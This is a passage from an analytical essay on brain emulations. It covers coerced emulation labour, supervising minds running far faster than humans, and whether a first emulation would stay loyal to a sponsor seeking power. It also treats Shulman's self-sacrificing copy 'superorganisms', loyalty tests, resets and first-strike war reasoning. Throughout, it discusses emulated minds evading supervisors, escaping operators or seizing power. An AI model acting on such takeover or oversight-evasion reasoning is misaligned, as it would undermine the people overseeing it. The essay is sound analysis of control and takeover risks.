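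- Under *debt*, the worker owes a fixed sum or a share of her earnings, but mostly chooses her own job and home. An emulation might work off the cost of its scan.
- Under *ransom*, the owner sells the rights back to the worker or her associates, often in return for a debt to someone better able to motivate her. An emulation's relatives might buy it from the sponsor. They would want the sponsor's saved copies too.

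Hanson expects full control to be most efficient for some jobs but not for most, because most jobs are complex and slavery damages motivation in complex work. He thinks debt would work well enough for those jobs.

Economic historians have found much the same pattern. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) distinguishes work that depends on effort from work that depends on care. An overseer can see whether a man is carrying ore fast enough and can hurt him if he isn't, but it is harder to frighten someone into being careful. In the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, forced labourers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free.

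Fenoaltea also compares the value of the property that slaves could ruin. In the American South, the livestock, tools and other easily damaged property that each slave worked with were worth about a quarter of an average slave's price. A Roman vineyard slave tended vines worth at least as much as he was. An emulated engineer is an extreme case by this measure, because another copy of her costs almost nothing beyond the hardware, while the software she is working on may be worth more than the rest of the company.

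Roman masters tended to use physical punishment for simple tasks and rewards for tasks that called for thought and initiative, according to Dari-Mattiacci's *Slavery and Freedom*. His *Slavery and Information* (2013) finds that in both Rome and the Atlantic world, slaves had a better chance of freedom if their masters couldn't easily judge their work. Temin's *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* argues that masters freed slaves often enough to make others cooperate and behave like free labourers. A Roman master lost the slave he freed, but a sponsor could free an emulation and put an earlier saved state to work the same afternoon. The sponsor would therefore give up little by promising freedom, and the promise might not be worth much to the emulation.

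This history fits Caplan's argument better than it first appears to, since he too thinks masters offer rewards because they can't tell what their slaves are capable of. He expects copying to solve that problem, but it would solve only part of it. Tests on copies would show how well an engineer does on problems with known answers, but much less about how well the engineer would do on a problem nobody has solved before. The operator could set ten copies to work on such a problem and compare the results, at ten times the cost, but ten copies of the same person might all do equally mediocre work.

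Caplan's best example of complex work done under threat is the Soviet nuclear programme. Stalin's scientists feared execution if they failed, could not leave, and built a bomb quickly. Hanson had argued that pain motivates only the most routine and physical labour, and that emulations would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates by torture. Caplan answers that this research is about people who are free to quit, a fair objection that undercuts much of Hanson's evidence. But a bomb is unusual among complex projects because anyone can tell whether it works. Threats might also get a faster chip out of an emulation, since a chip's speed is easy to test, but they would be a poor way to get political advice, because a bad plan can look sensible for years.

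*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) also supports part of Caplan's case. Employers normally have to offer people at least as good a deal as they could get elsewhere. In the paper's model, an employer can also spend money on force, which makes refusal worse and so lets the employer impose worse terms. Coercion increases workers' effort but always lowers total welfare, and workers with better alternatives face less of it. An emulation that exists only on one operator's machines has no other employer to go to, so the model would predict heavy coercion. But according to the abstract, coercion is more viable where workers don't have to make investments specific to one employer, such as learning its systems. Research on the sponsor's own emulation software would require a lot of such investment, which would make coercion less viable.

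*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) also argues that slaves would hardly be worth owning. Hanson expects that once emulations of about a thousand different people compete for jobs, almost all wages will fall to within about four times the cost of hardware. Owning a worker would then save little compared with hiring one, and even a small monitoring cost could cancel the saving. The financial incentive to enslave emulations would therefore be greatest at the start, before competition lowers wages. The emulated engineer in the earlier example would bring in $190,000 a year more than she cost to run, and a sponsor who paid her nothing could keep all of it.

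### How common slavery was

Hanson's argument also relied on the claim that slavery has been fairly uncommon. He wrote that foragers had no slaves, that slaves made up about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South, and that about 0.3 percent of people are slaves today, mostly through debt bondage. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) corrected several of these claims in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*. Hansen points out that the figure for the South is wrong, since slaves were at least 25 percent of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57 percent in South Carolina.

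Hansen had three other objections. In interviews, as many as 10 percent of former slaves reported a white father, compared with Hanson's figure of 1 to 2 percent, though the true share is unknown. Hansen knew of no historian who treats indentured servitude as equivalent to slavery, but Hanson had counted it as slavery for a limited time. Historians have found well-developed credit markets in the South, which owners used to buy slaves, but Hanson had suggested that poor credit markets might explain why owners didn't convert slaves into debtors.

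The population figures matter most here because they show that forced labour can be a very large part of an economy when the law supports it and the work suits it. The point about credit, however, helps Hanson a little. It leaves in place his preferred explanation, that owners kept full control because it was especially productive on plantations. That reason would apply less to emulations, since most of their work would be nothing like plantation work.

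He thinks slavery has declined partly because jobs have become more complex, states have become stronger and sabotage does more damage. The only changes he can think of that favour slavery are easier monitoring and better ways to prevent escape. Both could matter far more with emulations than they do now, because an operator can record everything that happens in a virtual office, although someone still has to look at the recordings.

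### Supervising a faster mind

The technologist Peter McCluskey raised this problem in a comment on Caplan's post. In Hanson's book, the typical emulation runs at a thousand times human speed. If a human owner checks in once a day, each emulation experiences a thousand days, or about 2.7 years, between visits. McCluskey estimated three or four years and compared such workers to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. He thought slavery had rarely worked well in such conditions.

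| Speed relative to a human | Subjective time between daily checks | Subjective time between hourly checks | Calendar time between checks if each subjective month needs one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 1 hour | 30 days |
| 10 | 10 days | 10 hours | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 6 weeks | 43 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 114 years | 2.6 seconds |

Checking an emulation more often helps only if someone can review the work. Hanson suggests that emulations might work twelve hours per subjective day. At a thousand times human speed, one emulation would then do 12,000 hours of work every calendar day. If the sponsor wanted one hour of human attention for every forty hours of work, it would need about 38 people on eight-hour shifts to supervise a single emulation, and each would see only a small part of what it did.

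The sponsor could replace each fast emulation with a thousand copies running at human speed. That would remove the long gaps between checks, but the sponsor would still have 12,000 hours of work to review each day, and a job that can't be split up would take nearly three years instead of a day.

Pausing is a better compromise. The operator could run an emulation for a subjective month, which takes 43 minutes, then stop it for the rest of the day while people review its work. The emulation would still do a month's work every day, about thirty times as much as a human, and the computers could run something else in the meantime. A patient sponsor might be happy with that, but a rival that ran its emulations without stopping would get more than thirty times as much work from each one as the sponsor did. McCluskey expected companies under close human control to be too static to compete with those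 whose managers had more freedom.

The sponsor may not face these problems at first. Early emulations may run no faster than people, for the reasons Sotala gave about parallel hardware, and ordinary supervision would then be enough. The problems begin when the sponsor speeds the emulations up to stay ahead of rivals.

Short-lived copies would also need less watching. Hanson expects most of the work to be done by "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire when it is over. An emulation that runs for eight hours has little time to develop plans of its own, and the next one begins from the same saved state. But that means the next one can't build on what the last one learned. When a reader suggested switching emulations off after each task, Hanson replied that in many jobs workers gradually learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers.

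Other emulations could supervise the workers, since they can run at the same speed. If each supervisor watched ten workers, and each senior supervisor watched ten supervisors, the whole hierarchy would add only about 11 percent to the number of emulations. But the chief supervisor is an emulation too. A human checks on her every few subjective years, and she decides what that human hears. The hierarchy still helps, because the sponsor can concentrate on a few minds instead of thousands. The sponsor could also assign inspection to temporary copies that read everything, report only whether they found a violation, and then end.

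McCluskey doubted that supervisors would side with the sponsor. He expected emulated managers to sympathise with emulated staff for the same reason that human managers sympathise with human staff. An emulated manager who believed that emulations had no experiences worth caring about would have little reason to care about her own future. He was less sure that emulated managers would have any sympathy for humans.

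Because emulations could run faster than humans, small risks would also add up quickly in human time. Caplan used this point against Hanson's hope that humans could retire on their investments. He calculated that if each generation of emulations has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance is around 40 percent per human year. That assumes about a hundred generations per human year, or 3,000 subjective years if each generation lasts thirty. At a thousand times human speed, there would be only 33 generations and the chance would be about 15 percent. Caplan thought docility would prevent a revolt, but it would have to be extremely reliable. At the same speed, even a tenth of his risk per generation would leave owners with about a 1.7 percent chance of losing their property every year.

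### Obedience at work and loyalty in a bid for power

A sponsor that can get an emulation to write software may still be unable to rely on it in an attempt to take over a country. A threat works if p × P > G, where p is the chance of punishment, P is how bad the punishment would be, and G is what the emulation would gain by disobeying. In ordinary work, the emulation might gain only a lighter workload, and the operator has many chances to catch it slacking. In a bid for power, it might gain freedom for itself and all its copies. The chance of punishment also falls, because the sponsor needs the emulation's help during the attempt and won't be able to punish anyone if it fails. If the sponsor already threatens deletion for missed quotas, it can't threaten anything much worse.

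Hanson thinks simulations could help keep emulations loyal. Emulations in his book agree to occasional tests that they can't distinguish from reality, so in any unusual situation they suspect a test and behave especially loyally. An attempted coup would raise that suspicion only if the sponsor could fake one convincingly, and the emulation may know more about the plan than the people testing it.

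Caplan and Hanson both compared the owners of emulations to shareholders. Caplan used the comparison to argue that humans would remain in charge without doing any of the work. Hanson, answering a reader who assumed that humans would control emulations from the start, asked how much control stockholders have over public companies. Shareholders can at least go to court when managers steal from them, and so could a sponsor running a legal business. But a sponsor plotting against the government would lose that protection, and the police would side with any employee or emulation that informed on it.

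Selecting for docility doesn't help much either, because a docile person tends to obey whoever is giving the orders, whether that is the operator, a thief with a stolen copy, or a police officer telling everyone to stop. A sponsor making a bid for power needs emulations that will refuse everyone else's orders.

Rebel armies have a related problem. *The economics of child soldiering* (Blattman 2010) describes research by Blattman and Bernd Beber on why some armed groups coerce recruits and others reward them. They theorize that able people have good alternatives and run away if coerced, so force and trickery work only on the less able. An emulation can't simply leave, so a sponsor could keep even very able emulations by force, but it would still have to worry about how well they did their jobs.

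In Shulman's scenario, copies of a few experts run a state's robots and watch its population. Some of these jobs would suit forced labour. Hanson lists advancing on a simple front line as a traditional use of full control, and calls drafted soldiers "slave-like". Supervisors could immediately check whether a copy had steered a robot down the right street or reported what a camera showed, but it would be harder to check a plan for the takeover or the work of whoever guarded the sponsor's own computers. For those jobs, the sponsor would need emulations that wanted it to win.

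## Would the first emulation take its sponsor's side?

An emulation starts out wanting what its original wanted, and being scanned doesn't make it want to help whoever paid for the scan. Critics of the takeover argument can therefore reply that the sponsor may own the first emulation, and the operator may be able to reset it, but the emulation might not see either as being on its side. Hanson wrote in 1994 that having loyal human-level AIs could be like owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as oneself. An emulation would have the skill, but its loyalty would depend on whose brain it came from and what that person cared about.

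### The founder and his emulation

Even a founder who scans himself may have different interests from his emulation, although they have the same memories and character. Suppose the founder wants to run his country and survives the scan. His emulation also wants to run the country, and only one of them can, so they are rivals. If the founder had instead wanted the country to abolish income tax, they would not be rivals, because a single vote in parliament could satisfy them both.

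Philosophers call a want indexical if it refers to the person who has it. Wanting to be president is indexical, unlike wanting the country to abolish income tax. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* compares the idea of oneself to a number in a computer's memory that gives the position of some data. On another computer, the same number would lead to different data. Similarly, the word "I" in the emulation's thoughts refers to the emulation.

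Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent, and copying would affect each differently. The first cares only about its own perceptions, so an emulation built this way would have no direct interest in the founder's. The second carries a fixed, detailed description of the individual it cares about. If that description fitted only the founder in his body, the emulation would go on serving him. The third begins by caring about everyone, then stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observations as itself. It would lose interest in the founder as soon as their observations differed, such as when he saw the laboratory ceiling and it saw a virtual office. Dai thinks humans can't have started out as the second kind, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain, though people may have acquired one later.

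An example in the comments on Dai's post shows how early the conflict begins. Someone is about to be copied, and one of the two copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Before the copying, a selfish person hopes the chooser will give the other copy two units, because both copies will be future selves, but a selfish chooser will take the one unit for itself. The person would do better to stop being selfish before the copying, if they knew how.

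If the chooser gives the other copy's pleasure a weight w compared with its own, it will give up one unit so that the other gets two only when 2w > 1. It must therefore care more than half as much about the other copy as about itself. Giving up rule of a country takes more concern for the other. If ruling is worth V to whichever of them does it, the emulation gets V by taking power and wV by leaving it to the founder. It steps aside only if w > 1, which means caring more about him than about itself, or if it would lose too much in a contest for power.

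A destructive scan removes the founder as a rival, but the people he leaves behind may not take the emulation's side. His deputy may have the passwords, his children may inherit the shares, and the board may like having a chief executive it can switch off. The emulation gets the founder's job back if these people accept it as him, but otherwise they will regard him as dead and the emulation as a valuable piece of software. The founder's plan therefore depends on whether other people, as well as he, believe that he survives as the emulation.

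### Is the emulation the founder?

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of one brain into two bodies, and both people wake up with the original's memories. The original can't be the same person as both, since they are different people, but his relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. Parfit called what does matter Relation R, which, unlike identity, can hold between one person and two later people. *What Matters in Survival* defines it as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause, which means roughly that memories, intentions and character carry over from the earlier person to the later one.

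If Parfit is right, the founder has as much reason before the scan to care about his emulation as about his own future. This is of limited help, because any struggle for power comes after the scan, when they are already separate people. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that, by Parfit's own definitions, Relation R also holds between the branches. Each would then have in the other what matters in survival, so even a selfish founder could let his emulation rule without losing much. But the paper treats this result as a problem for Parfit's theory.

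Chalmers makes the result hard to accept by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival might be some consolation, but from a self-interested point of view it would be much worse than surviving himself. The philosopher Jonah Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading a person is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have many instances, just as a book can have many copies. Even if the founder and the emulation were both instances of one person, only one of them could be president.

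Philosophers disagree about whether anyone would survive uploading. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed. When asked about replacing the brain with a digital emulation, 27.5 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, 54.2 percent chose death, and 18.4 percent gave other answers. More chose survival when asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person out of new matter, with 35.2 percent choosing survival, 40.1 percent choosing death, and 24.8 percent giving other answers.

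Doubts about whether a program can be conscious may explain part of the difference. In the same survey, only 39.2 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. The two groups of respondents also differed, since everyone got the teletransporter question but only about 1,000 people got the uploading question. Those were a random sixth of respondents, plus others who chose to answer extra questions. Only 23 percent of the philosophers invited took part in the survey, though when Bourget and Chalmers corrected for gender and specialism, few results moved by more than three percentage points.

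Answers also depend heavily on what people think makes someone the same person over time. Chalmers reports that in an earlier survey, from 2009, 67 percent of the philosophers who thought psychological continuity makes someone the same person said a teletransporter passenger would survive, and 22 percent said the passenger would die. Among those who thought biology does, 12 percent said the passenger would survive and 70 percent said the passenger would die.

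This suggests who would agree to become an emulation, though not what the emulation would want. Someone who thinks uploading is death is unlikely to volunteer for a destructive scan, unless they are dying anyway or care more about a cause than about themselves. The first emulation will therefore probably come from the minority who expect to survive uploading, and will wake up convinced that it is the original person. A founder's emulation would expect to get his company back. His deputy and his board might not share his belief, and if their views split as the philosophers' did, more than half would think he was dead.

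### Wyeth's case for loyalty

Cole Wyeth, an AI safety researcher, is much more hopeful about the emulation's loyalties. His post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) looks for a case in which a less capable agent could trust a more capable one to act on its behalf. The only one he finds convincing is a person with a faster emulation of themselves. He makes two claims:

- *Weak upload sufficiency:* a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original.
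- *Strong upload sufficiency:* near-perfect alignment between an emulation and its original is possible. The emulation could even act purely on what the original wanted before the upload, with no special concern for itself.

Wyeth is confident of weak upload sufficiency. He thinks strong upload sufficiency is roughly true of some people but not of others.

He reasons mostly by imagining his own case. He cares about future versions of himself about equally, whatever they run on, and expects this to stay almost as true after a split. As an emulation, he thinks he would be sentimental about his original, partly because he would remember not knowing which of the two he would become. Both would want to protect the same family and friends, and to reduce the same risks to the world. He half-seriously avoids squashing bugs as practice for not turning against himself.

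This is a reasonable forecast for someone like Wyeth, but it is one man's guess about himself, and he doesn't seem to want to rule anybody. Weak upload sufficiency also falls short of what a power seeker would need. Wyeth describes an emulation that becomes a singleton, guards its original carefully, and gives her protections and privileges to improve her life. She would be safe and comfortable but not in charge. He makes a similar point about parents, who care about their children but also impose their own values on them. If a founder's emulation thinks a thousand times faster than he does, it might treat him the same way.

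Wyeth accepts that mistreatment could turn an emulation against its original. If the original made it work constantly for no reward, it might try to escape and take over the original's life, which it remembers as its own. Torture could probably make almost any emulation act against its original, and running one 10,000 times faster than everything around it might drive it insane. He thinks competent people would avoid all this. A sponsor racing rivals might be less careful, since long hours, high speeds and threats are the obvious ways to get more work out of an emulation.

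The essay *3. Uploading* takes the opposite view, that even the best human uploads are "not aligned". It argues that a well-aligned agent would have to be more selfless than an extremely good parent, whereas humans are self-interested and power corrupts them. The essay is about whether humanity could trust an upload with superhuman abilities, but a sponsor would have the same worry, because ordinary self-interest is enough to make an emulation unreliable when it could take power for itself.

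Dai raised the problem of indexical values in the comments on Wyeth's post. Some people want to be powerful themselves, and would get nothing from a copy's success. Wyeth replied that his plan was meant to prevent AI from causing human extinction, and could survive some uploads failing to work out what they should want, as many people already do. This may be good enough for his purpose, but it doesn't help a founder who wants power for himself. Wyeth had already acknowledged in the post that it must be possible to "re-center" a person's values on the emulation, so that its success counts as theirs, and that this can fail for people whose values are highly indexical. A founder trying to take over a country is quite likely to be one of them.

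Other commenters worried about value drift. One said that his values had changed over the past ten years, so a copy running much faster than him would soon want different things, possibly within days at a thousand times human speed. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the way their values change. He feels protective of who he was 10 or 15 years ago, and finds it hard to imagine hating that person enough to let anyone kill him. He also thinks people's values become much more stable in adulthood.

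The commenter replied that people approve of their new values mainly because they are judging by those new values. He could easily imagine becoming, after hundreds of years, someone he would now find horrifying. His argument seems the better one where power is concerned. Wyeth's affection for his younger self is a good reason to expect that the emulation would spare its original, but he presumably doesn't still carry out every plan he had at twenty. A founder who wants his emulation to finish a particular project needs it to keep wanting what he wanted when he was scanned.

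Wyeth himself expects alignment to decay. He thinks that without deliberate countermeasures, an emulation would drift away from its original and have to keep studying her to know what she wanted. Strong upload sufficiency would decline to the weak kind, or perhaps disappear entirely. A destructive scan leaves no original to study. The operator could restart the first saved state and ask it what the founder would have wanted, but it would be another copy with interests of its own.

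### The hired volunteer

Wyeth's claims are about an emulation and its original, so they give no assurance to a sponsor who hires someone else to be scanned. If a volunteer survived the scan and her emulation was perfectly loyal to her, the sponsor would have paid for an emulation devoted to another person. The volunteer could ask it for favours, and a rival could bribe her to do so. A destructive scan, which kills the volunteer, prevents this, but the emulation may still care more about her husband and children than about the company. Looking after them would probably earn the sponsor more goodwill from the emulation than anything it could do for the emulation directly.

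Gratitude would help the sponsor at first. A volunteer with a fatal illness might feel that the sponsor had saved her life, if she thinks the emulation is still her. But that feeling might not last long by the sponsor's clock. If she runs at a thousand times human speed, by the end of the first week she will have lived about 19 years since the rescue.

A contract signed by the volunteer would give the sponsor less control over the emulation than it seems to, because people disagree about whether the emulation would be the same person. If it is, her promises bind it, but it should also have her rights and her pay. If it is somebody new, it never promised anything. A sponsor would like the contract to bind the emulation and the law to treat it as property, but it would be hard to find a principle that supports both. The emulation could accept whichever view suited it. It might also keep the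 volunteer's promises because she was someone who kept her word, which would help the sponsor more than a court order would.

Shared ideology is the most promising basis for loyalty in a bid for power. A volunteer who wants a cause to win, and doesn't mind who leads it, has few indexical values that would conflict with the sponsor's. Wyeth thinks completely selfless altruists might be roughly aligned with one another even if they aren't copies, but he suspects that each would build a slightly different ideal world. The history of revolutions suggests that small differences like these, which may not matter while a movement is weak, start to matter when it wins. An emulation that believes in the cause might also decide that the sponsor has betrayed it, and the sponsor would then be most at risk from the most fanatical supporters.

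The emulation also depends on the sponsor's hardware, so it has a strong reason to keep the sponsor in business. A bankrupt sponsor might sell the computers, with the emulation still on them, to someone worse. But this reason lasts only until somebody else offers the emulation a machine to run on.

But the sponsor may give the emulation good reason to resent it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, which a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of eager volunteers. Emma isn't an emulation of any one person, but an emulation of one person could be treated in many of the same ways. The company erases her memory when she makes undesirable choices. It deceives her into thinking she has escaped, to see what she will do. It finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just come back from a nice holiday,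 so it repeatedly gives her that belief.

Many of these are tests of loyalty, and an emulation that discovered them would have a reason to be disloyal. The volunteers' eagerness wouldn't make up for that, since none of them had to live through what Emma did. A sponsor can erase an emulation's memory of a test but can't stop it from suspecting that there have been others, because anyone who knows how emulations work will realize that such memories can be erased.

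The company in the story adjusts Emma's neural parameters as well as her memories, until she holds the values it wants, deeply and in a way that feels authentic to her. If a sponsor could do that, it would hardly matter whose side the emulation had started on. But Bradley and Saad give the company about ten million subjective years of trial and error for the stage that includes this work. The first sponsor probably couldn't do anything like this, because researchers can copy a brain without knowing how it produces loyalty. Crude changes might damage the skill the sponsor was paying for.

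An emulation with a grievance may also get a better offer from someone else. A rival company could offer it pay and a promise of no resets, and a government could offer it legal personhood. Either would first have to get a message to it, and the operator controls its connections to the outside world. The operator's own staff can reach it directly. An engineer could offer to run a copy of it on another machine in return for the sponsor's secrets, and the sponsor might never find out.

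These considerations suggest that a well-treated volunteer's emulation would work honestly for its sponsor, as a good employee does. But few employees would help their employer overthrow the government. A sponsor who wanted that help would need to find a volunteer willing to give it, whose reasons would last through the scan and years of subjective time afterwards.

### The revived dead

Someone whose brain has been in storage for decades has no history with the sponsor, but may be more grateful to it than a volunteer would be. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth argues in *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010) that preserving the brain and later uploading it is a cure for death. People who preserved their brains because they agreed with him would see waking up in a computer as proof that the treatment had worked, and the sponsor as something like their doctor.

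Others who preserved their brains may have wanted to be revived biologically rather than uploaded. Chalmers thinks reviving a preserved brain would be like waking someone from a long coma, so the original person would survive. Whether they would also survive as an upload depends on one's view of uploading in general. He points out that people who preserve their brains can leave instructions about what to do as technology develops. Suppose a woman asked to wait until doctors could restore her biological brain, but a sponsor sliced it for scanning instead. Her emulation would remember writing those instructions and might think the sponsor had killed her.

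The emulation would also depend on its sponsor more than a volunteer's emulation would. It would have no job, no money and perhaps no living relatives, and it would know only what the operator told it about the world. The operator could lie about the year, the government or the war that the emulation was helping to fight. The emulation might then serve very willingly, because it would believe it was serving its own side. But the lies would have to agree with each other and with any real data the emulation needed for its work, and the sponsor would be in trouble if the emulation discovered the truth.

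A sponsor might choose to emulate a dead person whose authority people still respect. Suppose the leader of a political party pays to emulate its late founder, whom members still revere. The founder's approval would help the leader only if he were free to give it in public, but he may remember the leader as a junior official he never liked. If members believed the emulation really was their founder, many would side with it against the leader.

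### Who gains if the emulation is disloyal

The sponsor can't assume that owning the first emulation will put it in power, but other people may not be better off if the emulation is disloyal. If the emulation refuses to take part in a coup, or tells the police about it, existing institutions keep their power. If it joins a rival, the rival gains what the sponsor loses. It might also take power for itself, using the same ability to copy itself and run fast that made the sponsor dangerous. For example, the copied experts in Shulman's scenario would still have the state's robots if they stopped obeying the state.

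The emulation might choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to. Dai asked Wyeth why the first uploads would decide to upload everyone else once they had power. Wyeth said he couldn't be sure he would be included, but would fight to be. He said that if he were in the first group, he would probably upload many rationalists (his own intellectual community) next and wouldn't try to become a singleton. He would probably be a much better ruler than most people who want the job. But even in this friendly example, the first person uploaded would decide who is uploaded next.

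The risk of disloyalty might at least discourage some attempts. A company director who expects the emulation to push her aside has less reason to fund one. The risk is less likely to deter a founder who thinks that uploading is survival, because he expects to be the emulation. If it took everything from the company for itself, he would consider his plan a success.

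## Would copies of one person act as a single group?

An emulation seeking power for itself would make copies of itself, and an ambitious sponsor would copy it too. How much either could achieve depends on whether the copies cooperate or quarrel like any other group of people. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would strongly favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's shared aims. He classes them with ant colonies and the cells of a body, which also evolved because cooperation was so advantageous.

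### What copies gain by accepting deletion

Suppose an emulated accountant does her best work for about two hours on a good morning. An operator who saves her state regularly can start a copy from that peak whenever a short job comes in. When the copy finishes, the operator deletes it and uses the computer to run another fresh copy. If the job needs preparation, one copy reads the files, and the operator saves its state and starts further copies from there, each doing a short piece of the work. No copy gets tired or bored, or stops to sleep. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. Hanson similarly puts the saving from short-lived copies at a factor of two or three.

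Deletion also lets an operator train copies by mass trial. The operator teaches thousands or millions of copies by different methods, tests them, keeps the best as the template for the next generation, and deletes the rest. If test scores follow a bell curve, the best of a thousand copies will typically score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Using a thousand times as many copies therefore increases the gain from one round by only about half. If half the variation in scores is luck, only half the winner's lead will carry over to its copies. But the gains can add up over many rounds.

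The operator could run the same kind of trial on the emulation software, with changes that imitate drugs, brain surgery or different genes. Shulman expects most of these changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. Some methods would work only on the person they were developed on, so rivals couldn't benefit from stealing them.

The third gain is control over copying. If a clan (all the emulations copied from one original) pays for years of such experiments and its improved members then copy themselves freely, wages fall and the clan never earns its money back. Members of a superorganism would limit their own copying because they all want the group to profit, so the group wouldn't need to go to court as a software company would.

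Many people might accept deletion on these terms. Someone who shares Parfit's view of survival could see being replaced by last night's copy as no worse than waking up after a party with no memory of it. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her plans and commitments. Even a selfish person has a reason to prepare her copies for this. If she cares equally about two future copies, she does best if they also care equally about each other, and mass trials might reveal how to train them to do so.

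Hanson agrees that emulations would see the end of a short-lived copy as a choice not to remember something, rather than as a death. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he says that deleting a copy made a few hours ago is usually a small loss, while erasing every copy of a trained emulation might be a great one. A copy that has lived for ten years, and has friends its siblings have never met, has far more to lose than one that lasts an afternoon.

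### Loyalty tests and resets

A sponsor that vets a saved state learns about every copy it will ever start from that state, so thorough vetting is more worthwhile than it would be for a single human guard. Shulman suggests psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software as it runs.

Suppose 10,000 copies each face a different staged temptation and none gives in. The sponsor can then be fairly confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 would give in to temptations of that kind. If a million copies later each faced one, up to 300 might still give in. Temptations the testers never thought of are more dangerous. Copies newly started from the same saved state think alike, so an argument that wins over one will probably win over most of the others. An enemy who stole the saved state could try arguments on it until one worked.

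Copies also change after the test. Shulman proposes that each copy consent to deletion after a limited time and be replaced by a fresh copy of the tested state. Unlike the people whom Karnofsky's ruler resets to stop them rebelling, these copies agree to the arrangement. But each replacement has only its original training, so it must catch up on open cases, new colleagues and the latest news.

If copies stay loyal for a time d and a fresh copy needs a time r to catch up, the operator has to reset the copies at least once every d and loses at least r/d of their working time.

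| Time a fresh copy needs to catch up | Share of time lost if copies stay loyal for a month | If for a year | If for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 1 week | 23% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 month | all of it | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1 year | all of it | all of it | 10% |

A gate guard whose memory was reset could catch up within minutes, but a diplomat who had spent a year getting to know the other side could not. Her counterparts might also be annoyed that she no longer remembered them.

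Written notes help at first, but they pile up. If each eight-hour shift leaves notes that take five minutes to read, the copy on the 97th shift spends the whole shift reading. The operator can avoid this by letting one copy live long enough to learn the material, then saving it as the new starting state. That copy may have drifted, but the operator only has to check one mind instead of a million.

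### A uniform army, police force and bureaucracy

Rulers depend on people who can disobey them. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, police officers may take bribes, and civil servants may leak information. Coup plotters look for such people. With Shulman's method, a ruler could staff the army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies of a few tested states, and replace each copy after a short period of work. No general would have his own following, and no regiment would have ties to a rebellious province. Hanson also thinks emulations make strong central rulers more feasible, partly because a ruler could put short-lived copies in the posts that require the most trust.

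Shulman imagines up to one such copy for each of the other residents. These copies could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal democratic constitution, but they could equally maintain "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He also thinks that mixed teams of copies could police treaties between clans.

This would take an enormous amount of hardware. A country of ten million people would need ten million emulations running at human speed, while the first emulation may need a large data centre to itself. A new regime would have far fewer copies, perhaps a few hundred to guard the ruler, the data centres and the communications network. That might be enough to prevent a palace coup but not to monitor the population.

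Uniformity also doesn't determine whom the copies obey. Loyal copies would give the sponsor an unusually reliable army, but if they came to think the sponsor had betrayed them, it might have no loyal units left to send against the rebels.

### Would a superorganism fear retaliation?

Shulman's most disturbing example is a war between two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care mainly about themselves. Both have weapons of mass destruction, and whichever strikes first destroys the other completely but loses 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation.

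Each self-concerned individual would face a 90 percent chance of death if her side attacked. She would favour attacking only if victory made her life worth more than ten times as much to her as it is in peacetime, so she has a strong reason to leave the other side alone.

The members of a superorganism care about what the group achieves, and they already accept deletion as a routine part of work. After the war, the group has a tenth of its members left and no rival, and it can restore the rest from saved states as fast as it can build computers to run them. Growing tenfold takes about 3.3 doublings of hardware. That would take a little over three months if hardware doubled monthly, as Hanson forecasts, but many decades at the present rate of economic growth.

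Losing computers might deter a group of copies from war even if the deaths did not. Hanson writes that emulations need not fear death but would "fear war's destruction". Since emulations live in data centres, an attack that killed 90 percent of them would probably also wreck 90 percent of the data centres, along with many power stations and chip factories. Knowledge would be easier to protect. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to archive themselves every five subjective minutes, so a group that kept its archives in a distant bunker might lose very little of what its members knew. But the group would recover in 3.3 economic doublings only if the surviving tenth of the economy could still make everything it needed, including chips to run the archived emulations.

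The attacker also has to consider everyone who stayed out of the war. If a third power was its equal beforehand, the attacker is now a tenth of that power's size, not counting whatever it can take from the ruins, and will remain so if both grow at the same rate. The example is therefore much more convincing in a world with only two powers.

In such a world, a patient superorganism might still attack if it cares about its share of everything the economy will eventually produce. Two equal powers at peace would each get half, while a successful attacker would get everything after a delay of a few economic doublings. Ignoring the delay, and assuming that a failed attacker would lose everything, the superorganism should attack if it thinks its chance of success is better than even. Shulman's example assumes the first strike is certain to work, but no attacker could be sure of that. The other side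 could also threaten to retaliate against the bunkers that hold the saved states, the one loss a superorganism can't recover from.

The humans in the attacking country have no saved states, so none of this reassures them. As long as humans decide whether to go to war, fear of death should restrain them much as it does now. The example describes a later world in which superorganisms make that decision.

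### Hanson's reply

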